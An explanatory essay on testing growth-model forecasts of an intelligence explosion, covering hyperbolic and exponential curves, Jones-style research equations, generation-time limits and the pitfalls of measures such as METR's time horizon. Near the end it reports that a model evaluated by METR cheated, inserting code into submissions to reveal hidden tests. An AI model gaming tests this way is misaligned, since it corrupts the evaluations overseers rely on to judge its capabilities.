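# Testing growth-model forecasts of an intelligence explosion

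## Growth models and the two ways to read a broken forecast

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so effectively that progress becomes many times faster. Forecasters who expect one often use a growth model, which is an equation for how fast a quantity grows, given its present level and the inputs to its growth. They fit the equation to past progress and extend the curve until growth becomes explosive. Such a forecast is hard to test because nobody has yet been able to check the equation beyond the existing data, where the explosion would occur. If new data depart from the curve, this could mean that the model has failed or that the explosion has begun.

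### The idea of an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than humans could. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good expected the sequence to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

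Good's premises leave open how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes, and the outcome depends on both. If every machine is better than its predecessor by the same percentage and every round takes a year, capability grows steadily, without an explosion. If each improvement is only half the size of the one before, capability approaches a ceiling. If the improvements don't shrink and each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for all of these possibilities, including those in which progress only speeds up by some multiple or the gains soon die out.

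In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to come, he expected the performance curves of computer hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Vinge did not put his argument into equations.

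The idea now gets attention well beyond futurism. The signatories of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the concern: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up until years of advances happen within months. Writers on the subject use "takeoff" to mean the onset and course of such an explosion in the world, as opposed to in an equation.

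### Three curves that start alike

Growth curves are easiest to tell apart by their proportional growth rate, which is the speed of growth divided by the present level. A town of 1,000 people that is adding 50 a year has a proportional growth rate of 5 percent a year. X stands for the level of whatever is growing, and dX/dt for the speed at which it grows.

In exponential growth, a quantity X grows at a constant proportional rate g, so dX/dt = gX and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

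In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as some power of its size. In the simplest case, the rate is directly proportional to size, so a quantity twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The equation is then dX/dt = cX², where c is a constant.

In logistic growth, the proportional growth rate falls to zero as the level X approaches a ceiling K. The equation is dX/dt = gX(1 − X/K). Plotted over time, X follows an S-curve that is steepest at half the ceiling.

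In this example, three quantities start at 100 and initially grow at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. One grows logistically, with a ceiling of 300.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 2 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 5 | 165 | 200 | 154 |
| 8 | 223 | 500 | 187 |
| 9 | 246 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 9.9 | 269 | 10,000 | 206 |
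| 10 | 272 | infinite | 207 |
| 20 | 739 | no value | 273 |

For two years the highest and lowest figures stay within 4 percent of each other. An observer whose measurements are off by 5 percent either way could not tell which curve the quantity was following, even though the hyperbola will go to infinity at year 10 and the logistic curve will never reach 300. By year 5 the growth rates have separated to 10 percent a year for the exponential, 20 percent for the hyperbola and about 7 percent for the logistic curve, but the levels are still of the same order of magnitude. Someone watching only the level would not see the hyperbola as an explosion until the last two years before year 10.

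Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, which is any growth whose proportional rate keeps rising. A rising rate does not by itself make a quantity reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow every exponential but still have a finite value at every date.

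### Infinity at a finite date

The hyperbolic column goes to infinity because its doublings get shorter fast enough. The quantity takes five years to go from 100 to 200, two and a half to reach 400, and one and a quarter to reach 800. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole endless series of doublings adds up to ten years. The formula for the level at time t is

X(t) = C / (T − t)

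with C = 1,000 and T = 10 in the example. As t approaches T the denominator shrinks towards zero, and X passes every number one cares to name. The date T is the model's finite-time singularity. Growth crowds up against it. The first tenfold increase takes nine years, the next takes less than eleven months, and the one after that takes about a month.

This mathematical sense of "singularity" is narrower than Vinge's. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in finite time. He found few people, if any, who thought the last plausible. Ord likewise doubts that anyone working on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues treat the infinity in their equation as the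 point where the model breaks down.

Some economists have gone further and ruled out any growth equation that yields infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg objects that this assumes a highly simplified model must hold forever. He points out that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as signs that the theory stops applying there. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe the present and near future accurately and fail later. Ord adds that a model that fits well for only a short period may still cover a lot of growth. In the example above, there are as many doublings between years 9 and 9.9 as in the previous nine years.

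The objection is a good reason not to reject all hyperbolic models, but anyone who accepts the early part of the curve and rejects the end has to say roughly where the curve stops being reliable. Otherwise, no observation before the singularity date could count against the forecast, and everyone already expects the curve to be wrong on that date.

### What a departure from the curve can mean

If the data depart from a forecaster's published curve by more than its stated margin of error, the gap could have several explanations.

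| Forecast | Data | Possible explanation | What would then be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Above the curve | Takeoff | AI is speeding up AI research enough to raise the growth rate, and the old equation no longer applies |
| Exponential | Above the curve | Extra inputs | Developers have added money, chips or staff faster than before; no feedback from AI to research is needed |
| Exponential | Above the curve | Faulty measure | Scores have risen faster than the ability they stand for, which may still be on the curve |
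| Hyperbolic | Below the curve | Wrong from the start | The feedback never had the assumed strength, and the early fit was a coincidence |
| Hyperbolic | Below the curve | Right until a limit | The feedback was real, and growth followed the curve until something scarce or saturated held it back |

An intelligence explosion is one way for an exponential forecast to fail. A model fails when the data depart from it by more than its stated error, or when somebody uses it where its assumptions no longer hold. A real explosion would make an exponential model fail in both ways, so it can be true both that the model has failed and that an explosion has begun. The dispute is over why the model failed and whether a rival model that included the feedback would have done better.

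Departures from the two kinds of forecast also differ in how informative they are. An exponential may hold for decades, so data well above it are informative. A hyperbola has to break downwards before its singularity date, since no measured quantity becomes infinite, so we learn less from the fact that data fall short of it than from when they do and at what level. If the quantity in the example followed the hyperbola to 5,000 and flattened out there, most people would say that the model had been right until it met a limit. If it stood at 150 in year 4, where the hyperbola gives 167 and the exponential 149, they would suspect that it had been exponential all along. But a hyperbola that ran into an early obstacle could produce the same figure, and we could not tell from the figure alone which had happened. Defenders of the 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026 faced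 a similar ambiguity once growth slowed.

Vinge's claim that old models fail at the singularity makes a broken forecast harder to interpret, because a believer can take a failed model as a sign that the singularity is near. But models fail far more often because they are bad. A sceptic, in turn, can attribute almost any acceleration to higher spending or to a test that overstates progress. Feedback and higher spending can also both contribute to the same acceleration. Better AI may bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which raise the growth rate further. An observer would then have to decide how much of the extra spending to count as an outside input and how much as part of the feedback.

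People already disagree in this way about AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two reactions to AI researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work. Some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others see something closer to the arrival of modern programming languages or the spreadsheet, useful tools that left people in charge of the work. A longer historical record would not necessarily help resolve the disagreement. Sandberg remarks that the centuries of technological and economic data in which people have tried to detect a singularity probably can neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. The mechanism that is supposed to drive one was not operating when the data were produced.

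### Three sources of model failure

A growth model can fail because its functional form is wrong, conditions have changed, or the measurements are bad. Each problem needs a different fix, so it helps to identify the cause before refitting the curve.

The functional form is the shape of equation that the modeller assumes before estimating any number in it. Someone who assumes an exponential and has only the first two years of the example will get a good fit whichever of the three curves produced the data. Careful estimation doesn't solve this, since it can only find the best exponential. A persuasive verbal argument doesn't settle the form either. Sandberg describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both wrote equations for the idea that better computers help people make better computers. Moravec's versions reached infinity at a finite date. Partly because he found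 infinite information implausible, Kurzweil preferred an equation in which X grows at a rate proportional to X times its own logarithm. That gives extremely fast growth but no singularity. The two men agreed about the mechanism, but whether the model had a singularity date depended on a term in the formula over which they differed.

A model of the right form can also fail because the world it described has changed. Developers may raise their spending, run short of electricity or training data, or automate work that people used to do. As Sandberg reports, the economist Robin Hanson found that two million years of estimated world output fit well to a short series of exponential periods, which seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. A forecaster in the farming era who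 had fitted an exponential would have been right for a very long time, then badly wrong within a few generations. The earlier data would have given little warning, because the change came from new technologies that were not yet in the record. In the table of cases, takeoff, extra inputs and a limit reached late are all changes of this kind. They differ in what changed, so information about the inputs is more useful here than another year of points on the curve.

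Bad measurement can make a sound model appear to fail or hide the flaws in a broken one. Scores on a test that reports the percentage of questions answered correctly must level off near 100, however fast the systems taking it improve, so the results will resemble a logistic curve. Measurement can just as easily exaggerate acceleration. Several writers have tried to measure the acceleration of history by listing great turning points and plotting the gaps between them. Sandberg warns that such lists are biased because more information survives about recent times and recent events seem more dramatic, which makes the gaps appear to shrink toward the present. Theodore Modis compiled one of these lists and concluded that the growth of complexity best fitted an enormous logistic curve, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental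 change was doubling every decade.

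## Deriving the explosion and finding where the equation stops applying

Many recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion use the same form of equation, which comes from economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in a September 2026 working paper. The singularity follows from it in a few lines of algebra, but the derivation relies on assumptions that have to fail at some point before the singularity date.

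### From research effort to a feedback loop

Let A be software quality, meaning how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields, and let E be the effective amount of research effort. Jones's equation for the speed of progress is

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how progress responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they fall short of that because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

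(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(−β) · E^λ

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. In Jones's theory, population growth offsets this by supplying more researchers.

Under full automation, research effort is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Chan and colleagues justify this step in two ways. If software progress lets AI systems run on less computation, a developer with twice the efficiency can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If it makes training more efficient, the developer gets better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues must then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to quality, which they call potentially questionable. Both justifications ignore bottlenecks in computation and data. Ord adds that the first describes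 an explosion of labour, because it increases the number of researchers without making any of them more intelligent.

Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

The proportional growth rate is now a constant times A^ε. If λ is larger than β, the rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

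Researchers usually state the condition for hyperbolic growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns parameter. (Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.) After A doubles, ideas are harder to find, so holding the growth rate constant takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. Full automation supplies exactly twice as much. When r is above 1, this is more than enough to hold the growth rate constant, so the next doubling is faster.

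Integrating the equation gives the path of A over time:

A(t) = A₀ · (1 − ε·g·t)^(−1/ε)

Here A₀ is the starting level and g is the initial growth rate. The bracket shrinks to zero at time T* = 1/(εg), where A goes to infinity. With ε = 1 and g at 10 percent a year, this is the hyperbola from the earlier example, which had its singularity at year 10.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues illustrate the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. They start with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, an initial growth rate of 15.4 percent a month. Li and colleagues calculate that the singularity then comes after 16.65 months.

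| Software quality (start = 1) | Month reached | Length of the latest doubling | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.94 | 3.94 months | 12.70 |
| 4 | 6.95 | 3.01 months | 9.69 |
| 8 | 9.25 | 2.30 months | 7.40 |
| 16 | 11.00 | 1.75 months | 5.65 |
| 32 | 12.34 | 1.34 months | 4.31 |
| 64 | 13.36 | 1.02 months | 3.29 |
| 1,024 | 15.53 | 0.35 months | 1.12 |
| 1,048,576 | 16.57 | 17 hours | 0.07 |

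The first doubling takes 3.94 months rather than 4.5 because growth speeds up during it. Each later doubling takes about 24 percent less time than the one before.

Chan and colleagues report a tenfold speed-up after about 17 months, which is later than the singularity in the table. The results differ because "doubling every 4.5 months" can be read in two ways. Chan and colleagues let the first doubling last the full 4.5 months and shorten the rest from there. Li and colleagues show that this reading puts the singularity at 19.00 months. For their own figure of 16.65 months, Li and colleagues treat 4.5 months as the doubling time only at the first instant. Either reading is defensible, but the choice moves the date by more than two months, so a forecaster who publishes a date has to say which one they used.

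The value of λ matters more. As Ord notes, λ should be at most 1 if it reflects duplicated work and coordination costs, which were Jones's reasons for including it. At 1.40, doubling the research force makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Setting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would lower r to just below 1 and remove the singularity. That comparison is too harsh, because estimating the equation with λ fixed at 1 would also have changed β. If β fell enough to leave r unchanged, the singularity would still occur, but at 23.3 months instead of 16.65. So r determines whether the equation has a singularity, and the timing depends on ε and the initial growth rate.

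The example is also outside the equation's tested range from the first day. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers have validated models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, while software that doubles every 4.5 months improves more than sixfold in a year. From the third doubling on, software quality also has to double in less time than a large training run, which can currently take three months or more. Developers can improve a model after training it, and more efficient training gets them to a given level of capability sooner, so the length of training runs doesn't refute the equation. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help, and they would have to help a great deal for software quality to double in 17 hours.

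### What modellers make of the infinity

Chan and colleagues argue that the equation must fail before A reaches infinity, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are, and hardware can only run so fast. They also expect r to drop below 1 eventually, as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Li and colleagues show that limits of this kind are enough to remove the singularity, because A never becomes infinite at a finite date if the rate at which improvements arrive levels off.

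Physicists distinguish between infinities that belong to a system and infinities that come from how it is described. Ord gives the example of Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 account of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that, unlike the infinity at the centre, it disappears in other coordinates.

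A measure of AI performance can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. Suppose we score a system by the average time it works between mistakes. If it becomes perfectly reliable at some date, the score goes to infinity, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. But if software quality is measured as computational efficiency, an infinite value would mean unlimited work from a fixed stock of chips. Changing the units wouldn't make that possible, so something the equation leaves out has to stop the growth before then.

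Several older models in Sandberg's survey specify what happens once their equations for explosive growth stop applying. One model of city growth assumes that wealth and innovation rise faster than population. It has a singularity, but its makers think resources would run short first and growth would turn into collapse. A city can postpone the collapse by overcoming the resource limit through innovation, but each postponement is shorter than the last.

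Rein Taagepera's model of population, technology and non-renewable resources also starts out hyperbolic. If resources run out first, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources remain, it grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. Both cases start from the same equation, so the singularity date alone isn't enough to determine what will end the hyperbolic growth or how long before that date it will end.

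### Small changes that remove the singularity

Economists raise A to a power because it is convenient, and Ord asks how much of the singularity depends on that choice. Assume only that the speed of progress is some function of the present level, dA/dt = f(A), and that f stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for every gain from the starting level to infinity gives

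T* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A goes to infinity on that date if this integral is finite, and never reaches infinity otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which rises without limit, so exponential growth has no singularity. For f(A) = A^(1+ε), the integral is finite for every positive ε, however small.

Some functions fall between the two. For f(A) = A·log A, the integral is the logarithm of the logarithm of A. It rises extremely slowly but without bound, so there is no singularity and A grows as a double exponential. Multiplying f by another log A brings the singularity back.

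Ord thinks A·log A could arise naturally if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil, who preferred this form, used a similar argument about the value of a network to its users. But he also derived double exponential growth from a model in which computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg sees no clear reason for that assumption. If more knowledge also brought more computing resources, Kurzweil's model would have a singularity too.

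These forms are hard to tell apart in early data. In the worked example, the growth rate is g·A^0.39, with A starting at 1. If the true rate were g·(1 + 0.39·log A), using the natural logarithm, it would start at the same value and at first rise just as fast, but it would belong to the A·log A family and produce no singularity.

| Month | Exponential | Logarithmic form | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
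| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 15 | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 42 | 377 |
| 18 | 16 | 148 | no value |
| 24 | 40 | 3,930 | no value |

After six months the two accelerating curves are only 3 percent apart, although one of them reaches infinity before month 17. The logarithmic form has no singularity, but by month 24 it is almost a hundred times as high as the exponential.

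Assumptions about what a single discovery does can matter just as much. Aaron, a theorist on the forum LessWrong, built a toy model in which research accumulates at a speed equal to the system's current intelligence. If each unit of research adds a fixed amount of intelligence, growth is exponential. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. One commenter replied that a clever trick more often improves efficiency by a percentage, such as 10%, than by a fixed amount. With that change, the model gives hyperbolic growth.

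Developers could also change the exponent if, as Li and colleagues suppose, they move a growing share of their automated workforce from capabilities research to other work, such as safety. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, growth becomes exponential if that share is 47 percent once A has risen tenfold and 85 percent once A has risen a thousandfold. If the share stays constant, the singularity still occurs, but later.

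### Generation time and delay

All these equations assume that an improvement adds to research effort the moment someone finds it. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round of this feedback loop the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it.

If progress is counted in rounds, each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite after any finite number of rounds. With f(A) = A², A grows hyperbolically in continuous time, but only double exponentially when f(A) is the gain per round. For A to reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total and A grows without bound.

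Bigger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Suppose the rounds last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. Their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If they instead last one year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they add up to two years, and A reaches infinity by then even if each round adds only one unit. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI progress, in Ord's retelling, has rounds that halve like this. AI researchers run on computers and double the speed of those computers, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

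A singularity can't happen if each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Progress in discrete steps is not enough to rule one out. Li and colleagues also study a model in which improvements arrive one at a time at random intervals, and it still explodes whenever r is above 1, because the average wait shrinks by a constant factor with each improvement of a given size. A falling doubling time doesn't show that rounds have no minimum length, since doubling times also fall if rounds of constant length bring ever larger gains.

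Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay. They suppose that a system needs a time D to go into use, so research effort depends on software quality as it was at time t − D. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on quality now:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k·A(t−D))^λ

Their proof divides time into windows of length D. During the first window, research effort depends only on values of A from before the start, so effort is finite and A can rise by only a finite amount. Effort in the second window depends on the values of A from the first, so A stays finite there too, and the same argument applies to every later window. Any fixed delay therefore prevents a singularity in this model, however short the delay and however large r is.

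Growth can still be very fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months in the long run. With a delay of 3 months and r = 1.386, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A would grow from 100 to 10,000 in about half a year and to 100 million in another half year.

The theorem describes the long run, and growth may be much slower in the first year or so. Li and colleagues' illustration assumes that A was constant before month 0. Under that assumption, with a 3-month delay and the parameters of the worked example, A rises only about eightfold by month 15, compared with tenfold for the exponential and 377-fold for the equation without a delay. The flat start lowers the delayed figure, but much of the difference is due to the delay.

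The proof also holds only if all the feedback passes through the delay. If developers could improve running systems immediately while slower retraining went on in parallel, the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Ceilings, speed limits and Ord's four phases

Real growth can hit a limit on the level of A or on its speed. Ord lists several possible ceilings on the level. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. Lower ceilings include the best performance possible with a given amount of energy and material, with silicon chips, and with neural networks running on those chips. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. An explosion could also stall much earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level or produce a perfect reasoner.

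If a speed limit caps how many units A can gain each month, its path straightens into a diagonal line. If the limit is on A's percentage growth rate, the path settles into an exponential. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely cause of such a limit. Some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

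He combines the two kinds of limit into a sequence of phases:

- Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
- AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs.
- The rounds get as short as they can, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
- A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

In the standard equation, full automation starts the feedback that makes growth hyperbolic, whereas in Ord's sequence most of the acceleration happens before full automation, and growth afterwards is fast but steady. The disagreement comes from Ord's assumption that every round improves A by the same factor. If the factor grew from round to round, growth would stay super-exponential even after the rounds stopped getting shorter, though still without a singularity. Evidence that full automation had arrived would not settle which account was right,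 because an observer would also need to know how long the rounds were and how much each one improved A.

### What the forecast claims without its infinity

A forecaster can drop the claim that A becomes infinite and still claim that doublings will keep getting shorter over some range of A. Chan and colleagues' main quantitative result is a claim of this kind. They conclude that if r stayed at the estimated values and no other bottleneck emerged, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In their model, A has risen several hundredfold by that point, which may still be well below any ceiling.

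The result still depends on generation time. At ten times the initial growth rate, A doubles about every two weeks. If a round of the loop still took three months, each new system would have to be about a hundred times better than the last, as measured by A. Otherwise, rounds would have to become much shorter, or developers would have to improve systems between rounds. The same minimum generation time that prevents a singularity could therefore also prevent a tenfold acceleration.

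A large speed-up doesn't require super-exponential growth. Ord gives the example of a single, permanent change in which AI makes research ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and he thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion. On a logarithmic plot, which turns an exponential into a straight line, the line would become steeper but stay straight. A forecast that each doubling would be 24 percent shorter than the last would therefore be wrong, even though a forecast of much faster AI progress would be right.

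In the worked example, the forecaster could make the stronger prediction testable by predicting shrinking doubling times only up to a 64-fold improvement, where a doubling takes about a month. The forecaster should also state a margin of error and how short they assume a round of development can get. If the third doubling took longer than the second by more than that margin, the forecast would have failed about seven months before its singularity date.

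## Choosing a measure of AI progress that can reveal an explosion

To check a forecast of shrinking doubling times, researchers must first decide what is supposed to double. Software quality, the A in the standard equation, is a theoretical quantity that they can't measure directly, so they use substitutes such as test scores. The choice of substitute, or even just of its units, can make steady progress look like acceleration or hide real acceleration.

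### The same chess results on three scales

Chess ratings come from a statistical model that assigns each player a strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose there are no draws and a chess program gains 100 points a year on an opponent who never improves.

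| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds, but measured by the share of games won, the program seems to have almost stopped improving. Ord points out that papers describing chess progress as merely linear could just as well have called it exponential. More games wouldn't show which measure to use, because all three columns contain the same information.

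Taking logarithms can also turn super-exponential growth into sub-exponential growth. The measure in Ord's example, which grew by 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month, roughly follows A(t) = e^(0.05t²) if it starts at 1. Its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows at a falling proportional rate. Two forecasters with the same data could therefore disagree about whether proportional growth was speeding up or slowing down if one used the measure and the other used its logarithm.

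A finite-time singularity remains after the change of scale. The base-10 logarithm of the hyperbola in the first example, 1,000/(10 − t), is 2 at the start, 3 in year 9, 4 in year 9.9 and 5 in year 9.99. It grows much more slowly than the hyperbola, but it also goes to infinity at year 10. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other, and shows that if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

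This helps a tester less than it seems, because nobody expects to observe unlimited growth. A tester can observe whether the fourth doubling took less time than the third, but the answer depends on the scale.

### Infinite scores from perfect accuracy

Ord calls an infinity a coordinate singularity if it comes only from the choice of measure, and an essential singularity if no change of measure would remove it. His example of a coordinate singularity is the mean time between failures, which simple arithmetic shows can look much like an explosion.

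Suppose an AI system works on hour-long tasks and fails at 10 percent of them. Its developers then reduce the failure rate by one percentage point every month. After t months the failure rate is (10 − t)/100, so the mean time between failures, in hours, is

MTBF(t) = 100 / (10 − t)

This is the formula for hyperbolic growth. The mean time between failures goes from 10 hours to 20 in five months, reaches 40 after another two and a half, and becomes infinite in month 10. Over the same period, accuracy rises linearly from 90 to 100 percent. The example contains no feedback, since the developers improve accuracy by the same amount every month.

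If the failure rate instead fell continuously at 10 percent a month, the mean time between failures would grow exponentially and accuracy would never reach 100 percent. By month 8 the failure rate would be 4.5 percent, compared with 2 percent in the hyperbolic case. On a test of 100 tasks, that means about four or five failures instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### METR's time horizon

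Perhaps the best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experts to attempt most of the same tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model makes six attempts at each one. METR then fits a curve for the probability P that the model completes a task of length t, which can be written as

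P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. t and H refer to human working time. An AI agent is usually several times faster than a human on the tasks it completes.

The logarithm of the horizon H plays the same role as an Elo rating, so if a model gains the same amount on the fitted curve every year, its horizon grows exponentially. In an explosion, H should take less and less time to double. But Ord compares the horizon to a mean time between failures and warns that even an infinite horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on this kind of task. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

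METR runs out of tasks long before that. To estimate H, it needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

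The resulting uncertainty is large enough to hide an acceleration or create the appearance of one. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace of about one doubling every four months. Error bars had historically been a factor of about two in each direction, according to METR (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate is noisy because the task set has few very long tasks and their human completion times are more often guesses. The journalist Timothy B. Lee concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

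Mistakes in the analysis can have a similar effect. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. Twenty percent is only a third of a doubling, but an error that is larger for longer horizons bends the trend upward, as a real acceleration would.

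How METR treats cheating matters far more. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one case, the model put code into its interim submissions to reveal hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
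| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest reading is at least four and a half doublings above the lowest. METR considered none of the readings robust, and judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to assess a model's danger, but someone testing whether the trend has broken can't use the trend to choose between readings.

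Even with unlimited long tasks, difficulty might not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving system would appear to progress quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that gain fell within the range where difficulty hardly changes.

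Errors in the human times seem to distort the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That is reassuring for a test of acceleration, though ErnestScribbler could not check for one possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, their fast times would make those tasks look too short, and the measured horizons would grow too slowly.

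METR published a revision on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The longer tasks raise the measure's ceiling, and the open-ended ones address the worry that automatically scored tasks are too tidy to represent research.

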